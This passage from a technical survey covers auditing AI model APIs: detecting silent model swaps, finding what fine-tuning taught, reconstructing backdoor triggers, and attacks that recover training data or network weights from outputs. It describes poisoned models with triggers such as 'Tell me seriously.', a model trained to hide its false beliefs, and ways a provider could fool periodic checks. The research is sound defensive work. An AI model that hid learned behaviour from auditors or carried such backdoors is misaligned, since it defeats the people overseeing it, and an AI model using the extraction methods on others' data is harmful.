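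B3IT's developers used an extended version with nine models of 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights. They tried 20,000 prompts per model and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. With five prompts and three new answers per prompt, the AUC was 0.90. The AUC here is the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher score than a test of the original. For models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was still 0.87. Checking every hour for a year would cost $2.20 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

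An AUC of 0.90 is high for such small changes, but too low to justify acting on every alarm. An hourly check runs 8,760 times a year, so even a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. A customer who checks often should wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

### Results on live services

B3IT's developers tested how common ties are in practice by searching 131 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The endpoints covered 78 models and 34 providers. Trying up to 2,000 prompts on each, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and the full set of five on 69%. They chose inexpensive endpoints and excluded those that added many tokens to a short prompt, so these percentages may not apply to the most expensive models.

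They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints from a different list, once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. Eight endpoints met this condition. One change matches Together AI's public changelog, which records that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-weight model. Two others involved a version of DeepSeek-V3 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected the same version to a newer one a few days before, and these two providers may have done the same. The remaining five changes have no known explanation.

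These results show that the method works on commercial services and can detect a real model replacement. Its rates of missed changes and false alarms can't be calculated from them, because the providers don't publish a full record of their changes. The confirmed change was also easy to detect, since the whole model was replaced.

A border input may also stop working after it has detected a change. Once the tie has collapsed to a single token, the prompt falls under the theorem's insensitive case, and the next small change may not alter its answer. The customer then has to find new ties, but this is cheap, since setting up the test cost less than half a cent per monitored endpoint.

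### Tracking log-probabilities

Ties matter less if the service returns log-probabilities, because these show a shift of 0.01 between two logits even when the tokens are not nearly tied. Chauvin and colleagues use the single letter "x" as their prompt and ask for one token of output. The longest of the 16 prompts they compared had 33 tokens and improved the AUC by only about one percentage point.

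The difficulty is that the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each returned log-probability as a random draw and compare averages:

1. Send the prompt N times in each of two periods and record the log-probabilities of the top tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one answer's list, give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher.
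3. Average the log-probabilities of each token within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the random split gives at least as large a difference.

If random splits rarely produce such a difference, the model has probably changed. This procedure, called a permutation test, requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

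On the original TinyChange set of five models and 290 altered copies, the AUC was 0.915 with ten answers per period. LoRA was the hardest change to detect. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as a single ordinary step. LoRA seems hard to detect mostly because it changes the weights so little.

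Hourly monitoring is similarly cheap with Chauvin and colleagues' method and with B3IT. Chauvin and colleagues put their cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $2.2 for B3IT, but their figure covers one request an hour and B3IT's covers 15. Collecting a complete set of ten new answers every hour would raise their cost to about $1.4 a year. The greater obstacle to their method is access, since only 23% of the endpoints that responded to them on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities.

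The researchers monitored 189 endpoints that returned log-probabilities, across ten providers, for more than four months. They raised an alarm only if the test score exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, which a customer might expect to stay the same because the developer has published a fixed set of weights. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details.

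### Comparing whole answers

B3IT and log-probability tracking look at the first token. An older approach compares complete answers. In Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), *Model Equality Testing*, the tester collects answers from two services, or from the same service at two times, and measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them. A function k scores the similarity of any two answers, and

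MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are answers from the first source and b and b′ from the second. If the sources are the same, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the result is zero.

For single-token answers, let k be 1 if two tokens match and 0 otherwise. Two answers to a tied prompt match half the time. If the model later always returns one of the two tied tokens, the new answers always match each other and match the old ones half the time, so MMD² = 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. For longer answers, *Model Equality Testing* counts the positions at which the two texts agree. This is fast, but it compares the words or characters at each position separately, so it can't distinguish two models that have the same frequencies at every position but combine the words differently. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same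 statistic to the tools that an AI agent chooses to call, so a tester can check for changes in the agent's choices without comparing its text.

In tests by Chauvin and colleagues, *Model Equality Testing* had an AUC of 0.67 with 25 prompts, 50-token answers and a temperature of 1. It needed far more text than log-probability tracking and detected changes less reliably. A test that scored a model on 100 algebra questions had a higher AUC of 0.878, but used even more tokens.

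B3IT's developers improved the older method by setting the temperature to zero. Its AUC then reached 0.88 on their version of TinyChange, at a cost of $67 a year, about 30 times that of B3IT. At the same cost as B3IT, it reached only 0.61. A lower temperature can help even though most prompts have a single top token, because a long answer contains many choices between tokens. Some of these choices are probably near ties, and a change at any one of them can alter the rest of the text. Generating long answers is therefore another way to find near ties, but it is less efficient than testing ones already found.

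### Comparing a service with a reference model

A test for changes over time can't detect a compressed model that the provider has served from the start. Detecting one requires a reference that the customer trusts.

For open-weight models, she can run one herself. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt once to the provider and 100 times to a local copy. They score each answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the local model's list of likely next tokens. They then find where the provider's score falls among the 100 local ones. If 80 local scores are lower and ten are equal, the result is a random number between 0.8 and 0.9.

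If both models are the same, these results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many prompts. If the provider's model tends to choose tokens to which the local copy assigns low probability, the results cluster near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical method, measures how far the results depart from an even spread.

The prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT, so a provider can't easily recognise the test. The provider might still serve the right model for some requests and a cheaper one for others. Zhu and colleagues simulated this by varying the share of substituted answers from 0 to 100% and averaging the detection rate over all shares. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test no better than chance would have an average detection rate of about 5%.

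| Compressed model | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |

With 100 ordinary prompts, the test detects 4-bit compression fairly well but barely detects 8-bit compression. Hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety behaviour were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. The low figures for 8-bit models fit the low-temperature theorem, because the test samples at a temperature of 0.5 and doesn't search for ties. Special prompts would make the test more sensitive, but they would also reveal that it was a test.

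Customers who buy access to a closed model through a reseller, or relay, can't run the model's weights themselves as a reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) uses the developer's official API instead. The audit asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have different preferences when they choose "at random", so the frequencies of their choices serve as a fingerprint.

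The auditor asks the official service each of five questions 1,000 times and the relay 50 times. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of choices for each question and gives a p-value, the probability of so large a difference if the services behave identically. A formula then combines the five p-values:

t = average of tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

A very small p-value produces a large tangent, so one informative question can decide the result. If four questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.0001, the combined p-value is about 0.0005, while a plain average of the five is about 0.4.

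Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and all 240 ways of passing one off as another. The hardest replacement to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, still had an average p-value of about 0.005. For four models on which they measured accuracy in more detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Auditing one of these models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus at most $0.96 for reference answers that the auditor can reuse. In simulations, the same fingerprints identified the substitute among 15 candidates with 98% accuracy after five answers per question.

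This audit solves an easier problem than B3IT does because it distinguishes entire models. The experiments don't test whether it can detect a single step of fine-tuning or slight compression. The table compares the methods by what the tester needs and what each check involves.

| Method | What the tester needs | Answers per check | Measured detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | Text, and the service's earlier answers | 15 of one token | AUC 0.90 on TinyChange (nine models) |
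| Log-probability tracking, by Chauvin and colleagues | Log-probabilities, and earlier ones | 10 of one token | AUC 0.915 on TinyChange (five models) |
| *Model Equality Testing* | Text, and answers from a reference or an earlier date | 250 of up to 50 tokens | AUC 0.67 on TinyChange (five models) |
| Rank-based test, by Zhu and colleagues | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 of up to 30 tokens, plus 10,000 local ones | Average power of 0.39–0.64 for 4-bit and 0.05–0.13 for 8-bit models |
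| Relay audit, by Miao and colleagues | Text, and a trusted service | 250 short ones | Over 99.5% correct decisions on whole-model replacement |

### False alarms from hardware and batching

Servers usually process requests from many users together in batches. Chauvin and colleagues cite work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that traces much of the variation in a model's output to changes in batch size. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Providers may also send successive requests to different types of graphics card. For these reasons, GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for the prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks in which its average behaviour seemed stable.

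A tester can measure this noise and allow for it, as long as the noise stays the same. The B3IT experiments mixed laboratory queries with simulated traffic so that the reference answers would contain realistic variation. On a live service, though, a customer might record her reference at a quiet hour and check at a busy one. The balance between two nearly tied tokens could then shift even if the model hasn't changed. Spreading the reference queries over a day or more should reduce the problem.

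Zhu and colleagues' controls suggest how large the effect of hardware can be. The study compared the same three models on two types of graphics card. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the rank-based test detected a difference in 6% to 9% of trials, and the MMD test in 8% to 14%.

Formatting can cause a much larger error. For Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test reported a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the MMD test's rate fell to 21%. One of the 37 alarms in the log-probability study probably has a similar cause. The names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an update to the tokeniser.

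### Reasoning models and restricted interfaces

Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The test can use the first token of this reasoning if the service returns it, or the first token of the answer if the customer can turn reasoning off. Neither was possible on Amazon Bedrock for two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. B3IT's developers couldn't see the first token these models produced, so they counted both among the endpoints without border inputs. A customer could still compare the visible answers, but would have to pay for the hidden reasoning every time.

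A provider can also make such checks more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. More simply, a dishonest provider could easily recognise a single-letter prompt that arrives every hour and answer it with stored copies of old results. Chauvin and colleagues reply that storing results for every possible prompt would take too much memory, and that inconsistencies elsewhere might expose the deception. A customer can make the deception harder by changing her prompts regularly, which is cheap with a method that accepts almost any prompt.

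### Changes that leave the weights alone

Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that the weights have changed. In three incidents in 2025, someone deployed a modified system prompt for the chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A test of the model's answers could have detected these changes, even though the weights may have stayed the same.

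Miao and colleagues measured how easily this happens by keeping the model fixed, changing only the settings around it, and running their audit against the original reference. With minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits. With moderate changes, such as a request for answers in a particular format, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits. With larger changes, such as an instruction to prefer the last option, GPT-6 Sol failed every audit. A relay that serves the model it advertises can therefore fail the audit because it adds its own instructions.

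Chauvin and colleagues consider any lasting change worth reporting, whatever its cause, because it can affect research results and software that depends on the model. That is reasonable for a customer who wants a stable service. It is less helpful to someone who suspects a backdoor or harmful fine-tuning, because a broken tie on a random one-token prompt doesn't indicate how the model's behavior has changed. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their test as a cheap first check that triggers a more detailed investigation.

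## Inputs that show what fine-tuning taught

To find out what a model learned when its weights changed, an auditor can look for inputs that the old and new versions treat differently, and see what those inputs have in common. If she has both versions, she can search for such inputs directly:

maximise over x: D(f(θ₀, x), f(θ₁, x))

Here θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ₁ for the new ones, and D for a distance between two outputs.

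The search for sensitive samples doesn't use the direction of the weight change, because it isn't known yet. Comparing two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) gives the direction. In the two-weight classifier z = 2x₁ − x₂, the sensitive-sample objective rates all inputs of length 1 equally. But if the weights change by (0.1, −0.2), the score rises most for one of those inputs, (0.447, −0.894), by 0.224. That input is the weight change rescaled to length 1, so it also shows that the classifier learned to count x₁ more towards "cat" and x₂ more against it.

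Results for deep networks are rarely this readable. An unrestricted search may return noise that distinguishes the two models but means nothing to a person, so practical methods restrict the search to words or choose inputs from ordinary text.

### Searching for words that an image generator draws differently

*DriftScope* (Laria, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-checkpoint objective to text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a prompt. Developers fine-tune these models to add a concept, such as a particular dog, or to remove one, such as nudity.

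Either change can damage unrelated concepts without affecting the usual quality scores. One removal method, SPM, barely changed the distribution of images. Its Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of images, was 3.6, compared with 322 for a method that nearly ruined the model. Laria and colleagues also classified photographs using each model's own images as examples. After SPM, accuracy on the worst-affected CIFAR-10 class fell by 18.9 percentage points.

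DriftScope searches for the affected words as follows:

1. Take a template such as "A photo of a ___" and put a soft prompt in front of it. A soft prompt is a list of adjustable numbers in the place where the numerical codes of words would normally go.
2. Feed both to a masked language model, a network trained to fill in blanks, which gives every word in its vocabulary a probability.
3. Choose a word with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which replaces the all-or-nothing choice with a smooth approximation that has a gradient. A fixed table translates the word into the image generator's vocabulary.
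4. Run the original and the fine-tuned generator on the completed prompt, starting from the same noise, for the first four denoising steps.
5. Measure how far their cross-attention maps differ. These maps record how strongly each part of the picture depends on each token of the prompt.
6. Adjust the soft prompt to increase the difference, keeping both generators frozen, and repeat.

The quantity that the search maximises is

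D(p) = (1/S) Σₛ Σₗ ‖Aₗ(θ₀, p, zₛ) − Aₗ(θ₁, p, zₛ)‖₁

where p is the prompt, zₛ is one of S samples of starting noise, Aₗ is the attention map at layer l, and the norm adds up absolute differences. Averaging over several noise samples favours words that separate the models consistently. Laria and colleagues ran the search 100 times for each of five templates and kept the five words that came up most often.

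To check the words, they generated 100 images per word with each model and compared matching pairs using CLIP. A similarity of 1 means CLIP detects no difference between the two images. For comparison, they reversed the objective to find words on which the models differ least.

| Fine-tuning method | Base model | Similarity, high-drift words | Similarity, low-drift words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM (removal) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
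| ESD (removal) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Scissorhands (removal) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DreamBooth (addition) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| DreamBooth (addition) | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| DreamBooth (addition) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

After SPM removed churches, the words were "church", "sermon", "house", "funeral" and "priest", and after it removed Van Gogh, they were "painting", "painter", "poet", "picasso" and "moon". Someone who didn't know what SPM had removed could guess it from either list.

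The other lists are harder to interpret. After ESD removed Van Gogh, the search returned "child", "text", "words", "friend" and "pair". Laria and colleagues regard such words as unexpected side effects, but they could also be noise, since ESD's high-drift and low-drift words differ little in similarity. The search seems to have failed on Stable Diffusion 3.5. For a model fine-tuned on a car, "girl", "woman", "man" and "boy" appear among both the five most and the five least affected words.

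The experiments also don't show that the optimisation was necessary. Each template has one blank, so an auditor could score a few thousand common nouns in it without using gradients. Laria and colleagues compare their words only with the low-drift ones, not with such a list or with random words. A gradient search has a clearer advantage when the prompt has several blanks and too many combinations to try.

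DriftScope needs white-box access to both checkpoints, because it uses attention maps from both generators and sends gradients back through them. The paper nevertheless describes the method as needing no access to model internals, or none beyond standard attention outputs.

### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning favours

Because a language model computes logits at every position in a text, an auditor can learn a lot from ordinary text without searching for special inputs. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same web text and compute, for each token v and context x,

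Δᵛ(x) = (logit of v after fine-tuning) − (logit of v before)

With the default settings, they do this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then rank the tokens by how often each was recorded. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes tends to raise the logit of "cake" even in texts about something else, though the rise may be far too small to change the model's answers.

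The two models must share a tokeniser, but the auditor doesn't need the models' weights. Complete log-probabilities would give the same ranking as logits, but a list of the top few tokens isn't enough, because many of the rising tokens rank much lower.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a public copy of an auditing game, in which researchers look for behaviour that others have hidden in a model. The game's developers had trained Llama 3.3 70B to believe 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal them. The table lists some of the tokens that rose most, with the share of positions at which each was in the top 100.

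| Text | Token | Share of positions | Related false belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "AI" | 60.6% | The common theme of all 52 |
| Web pages | "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| Web pages | "chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| Web pages | "atomic" | 11.5% | They like to see the atomic number of any element mentioned |
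| Multilingual text | "color" | 16.8% | They prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
| School maths problems | "odds" | 14.5% | They prefer probabilities written as odds |

Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. That is impressive for one pass over unrelated text, but they matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without the list would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model had learned about it. The last two rows also show that the choice of text matters, because multilingual text and maths problems produced tokens related to beliefs about Spanish and probabilities, respectively.

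If a model has learned several things, one ranked list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also use non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose logits tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, the method produced one group about baking and one about programming. A third group was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

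### Differences in activations on random text

With access to the inner layers, an auditor can read the trace of fine-tuning before it reaches the output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, take 10,000 random texts, record the activations of both models in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens, and average the difference:

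δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the list of activations at position j. They interpret this vector in two ways. Patchscope inserts it into another prompt and reads off which tokens the model then predicts. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes, which pushes its answers towards the subject of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers steered a model trained on false cake-baking facts, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced text about a baking method.

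The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned from fine-tuning, and another language model graded its answer from 1 to 5. An answer generally had to identify the broad subject to get a 2, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent received | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
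|---|---|---|
| Activation results and five prompts to each model | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts to each model | 39% | 1% |

One of the models was trained only on number sequences generated by a model with a preference for cats. The trained model acquired the same preference, and the agent identified it from the activation results alone.

Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its training loss by representing cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along δ with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training documents worse, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

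This explanation implies that more varied training data should hide the trace, and it did. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated document for every relevant one, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. The 91% success rate therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning and is weak evidence about a typical update to a commercial model.

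Diff Mining works better when the training data is mixed with unrelated documents. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on versions of a small Qwen model trained on the false cake-baking facts, with up to two unrelated documents for every relevant one. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio and led to better grades for the agent. The comparison covers only one subject and one base model.

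Training a dictionary of features on both models is another way to compare their activations, but it takes more compute. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 200 million tokens. The auditor picks the features that belong mostly to the fine-tuned model and reads the texts that activate them most strongly. The inputs are again ordinary texts, but the auditor uses learned features to choose which ones to read.

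### Comparing answers, and when a search helps

Someone who can only exchange text with the two models can still compare their answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to both models. A language model described the differences within each pair of answers, and software grouped similar descriptions. The language model then summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". A language-model judge tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

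For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the method produced the hypothesis that the fine-tuned model gave unethical or dangerous advice. This hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts (about 17), but it identified the right model every time it applied. The method also detected that answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public, it detected an undocumented change in formatting. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by a direct count that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

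It failed on a Gemma model that had learned to assume that the user is a woman. Only a few of the 1,000 prompts could reveal this assumption, and the model rarely showed it even on those. Another method, which compares the answers using learned features, also missed it.

The failure suggests when a directed search is worthwhile. If a behaviour appears on one ordinary prompt in 30, as the harmful advice did, 1,000 prompts will show it many times. If it appears on one in 10,000, 1,000 prompts have only a 10% chance of showing it at all, and a single case would be hard to recognise as a pattern. Looking at logits or activations helps with some rare behaviours, because these can shift even on prompts where the answer stays the same. But a backdoor that responds to one particular phrase may have no detectable effect on text without that phrase, so the auditor has to search for the phrase.

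### Recovering training data from an update

An attacker can use the same comparison to recover private data. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, consider someone who can query a language model before and after an update and see the probabilities of the next tokens. For a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₙ, they define the differential score as

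DS = Σᵢ [p₁(tᵢ | earlier tokens) − p₀(tᵢ | earlier tokens)]

where p₀ is the old model's probability and p₁ the new one's. Sequences with a high score probably come from the new training data. A relative version divides each term by p₀, so it gives more weight to unlikely tokens. A rise from 1% to 11% and a rise from 50% to 60% both add 0.1 to the plain score, but they add 10 and 0.2 to the relative one.

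The attacker can't score every possible sequence, so she uses beam search. She scores every token, keeps the best ones, extends each by every possible token, and again keeps the best. The search needs no gradients, and the sequences it returns are both the inputs and the leaked data.

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it on the same comments plus 940 messages from a newsgroup about the Middle East. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that compared the retrained model with the original returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. The phrase occurs six times in the newsgroup messages and never in the Reddit comments. A similar search that used only the retrained model didn't return it in the top 10,000 results.

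Deleting data can expose it in the same way. If a company retrains a model without one user's messages, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and look for sequences whose probability fell. Fine-tuning a public model on private documents is also risky, because every attacker already has the original. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that adding harmless data to the update didn't reliably prevent leaks. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example, reduced leaks but made the models less useful. Returning only some of the predictions also weakened the attack, without that drawback.

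Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem for classifiers in *Updates-Leak*. They sent a fixed set of inputs to a classifier before and after an update, and trained a second network to reconstruct the new training data from the changes in the returned probabilities. Diff Mining later used this kind of comparison for auditing. Its logit differences are closer to the relative score than to the plain one, because they measure the ratio of two probabilities and so can be large even for tokens that remain unlikely.

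### Reconstructing the trigger of a backdoor

A company that buys a finished model may have its weights but no original to compare them with. It can still look for a backdoor by trying to reconstruct the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, by Bolun Wang and colleagues (2019), does this for image classifiers. For each class t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign almost any image to t:

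minimise over m and Δ: average loss(f(x with patch), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here m is a mask that sets where the patch goes, Δ is its pattern, and the last term penalises large masks. A patch large enough to cover the image with a cat can make any classifier output "cat". But if an attacker has trained the classifier to output "cat" whenever a small yellow square appears, a very small patch is enough. The method therefore compares the patches for all classes and flags a possible backdoor if one is much smaller than the rest.

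A reconstructed trigger is an adversarial example, since it makes a fixed model answer wrongly, and gradient descent finds it in much the same way. It is also evidence that the weights were tampered with if it is unusually small or unusually easy to find compared with patches for the other classes. A working patch alone doesn't show tampering, because ordinary models have adversarial examples too. The other classes serve as the comparison because the original model is missing.

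The search is harder in language models because a trigger consists of separate tokens. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion three-token triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) avoids a token-by-token search by using reinforcement learning to train a language model that generates triggers. To remove the backdoor, the defender then fine-tunes the suspect model on correctly labeled texts that contain the generated triggers. This method starts from the poisoned training data, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

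Natural language also contains words that change a classifier's answer for legitimate reasons. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative training reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and labelling them positive. Adding the phrase to negative test reviews then made the model label all of them positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a clean model.

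They then added each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews as a possible trigger and measured the margin, the average probability of "negative" minus that of "positive". "Effective" lowered the margin most. The real trigger word, "seriously", ranked 830th. A clean model gave a similar list, headed by "loves", so a word that easily changes the label isn't by itself evidence of a backdoor.

Li and colleagues solve this with a penalty. They look at an inner layer and measure whether a candidate moves a negative review in the same direction as the difference between negative and positive reviews. A word such as "delicious" should do so, because it makes the text more like a positive review. A trigger changes the label without making the text more positive. The search minimises

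J = M + λC

where M is the margin and C is the average cosine similarity between the two directions. The table shows some of the results for λ = 50.

| Token | M | C | Rank by M | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Effective" | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| "adept" | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| "MUST" | 0.422 | 0.213 | 5 | 724 |
| "infectious" | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| "seriously" | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

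The improvement for "seriously" is large, but the exact ranks are doubtful. "MUST" has a lower J than "infectious" under the formula, so it should rank ahead. The penalty also has a very large weight. With λ = 50, a difference of 0.04 in C is enough to offset any possible difference in M, which ranges from −1 to 1. The ranking therefore depends mostly on whether a token resembles positive language and only slightly on whether it changes the label. Li and colleagues report that their full methods, which build triggers one token at a time, recover the real triggers on several tasks and models. The defender needs the weights and a few clean examples of each class.

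If the original model is available, the two-checkpoint objective should make such a penalty less important, because "delicious" would sway both versions and its effect would largely cancel out. Li and colleagues observe that a defender who has a clean model can use it instead. The clean model would still help an investigator who wants to know what the attacker planted.

When a model writes free text, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target answer, and has no short list of classes to try. BAIT searches for the answer and ignores the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given the first token of the target answer, will complete the rest even without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and examines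 the probabilities of what follows. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same text after every prompt, that text is probably the attacker's target. This reduces the search from quadrillions of triggers to one pass through the vocabulary, and it uses the model's output probabilities instead of its weights. Stock phrases such as polite refusals might also continue the same way after many prompts, so a poorly chosen threshold could cause false alarms.

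Methods that search for the trigger and the target together have done poorly on such models. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes tests on language models with triggers made of two random phrases. The researchers first counted a reconstruction as successful only if it made the model produce the reconstructed target word for word. Every baseline method scored zero by that standard on almost every model, so the researchers switched to measuring partial overlap between the texts.

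Some poisoned models have no trigger. For example, an attacker can train a coding model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. Trigger reconstruction can't work on such a model, so the defender has to examine its answers to normal prompts.

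## Recovering the weights of a ReLU network from numeric outputs

An attacker can solve for the weights of a small ReLU network almost exactly if the service accepts any real numbers as input and returns its outputs at full precision. The useful inputs are critical points, which put one hidden unit exactly on the boundary between off and on.

### Why each bend belongs to one unit

A ReLU unit multiplies its input by 1 if the input is positive and by 0 if it is negative. As long as no unit switches, a network with two hidden layers therefore computes

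f(x) = A₃D₂A₂D₁A₁x + c

Here Aᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, and c is a constant that collects the biases. Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Within such a region, f is a linear function plus a constant. Many of these regions join at their edges, so the network as a whole is piecewise linear.

At a critical point, one diagonal entry changes between 0 and 1 and all the others stay the same. The slope of the output jumps there, but the output itself is continuous because the corresponding unit's value is zero. The change in slope comes only from paths through that unit, so it contains information about the unit's weights.

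A network with one input and two hidden units shows how much an attacker can learn from the bends:

f(x) = 3·max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, 2 − x)

| Range of x | Active units | f(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Second | x − 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 2 | Both | 7x − 5 | 7 |
| Above 2 | First | 6x − 3 | 6 |

The slope changes by +6 at x = 0.5 and by −1 at x = 2. In general, a unit a·max(0, wx + b) changes the slope by a|w| as x increases past its bend. Each change therefore equals the unit's output weight times the size of its input weight, here 3 × 2 and −1 × 1. No query can separate the two factors, because 3·max(0, 2x − 1) and 6·max(0, x − 0.5) are the same function.

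The jumps also don't show which side of its bend each unit is active on. For example, 6·max(0, x − 0.5) and 6·max(0, 0.5 − x) are different functions, but both have a jump of +6 at 0.5. Here the attacker can work out the sides from the slope to the left of both bends. The four possible combinations of sides would give slopes of 0, 1, −6 and −5. The measured slope is 1, so the first unit is active to the right of its bend and the second to the left. With n units, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

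### What an attacker can recover

Outputs determine the weights only up to changes that leave every output the same. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists several such changes: reordering the units in a layer, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, merging two identical units, and removing a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. The attacker therefore recovers an equivalent network, which computes the same function with different weights.

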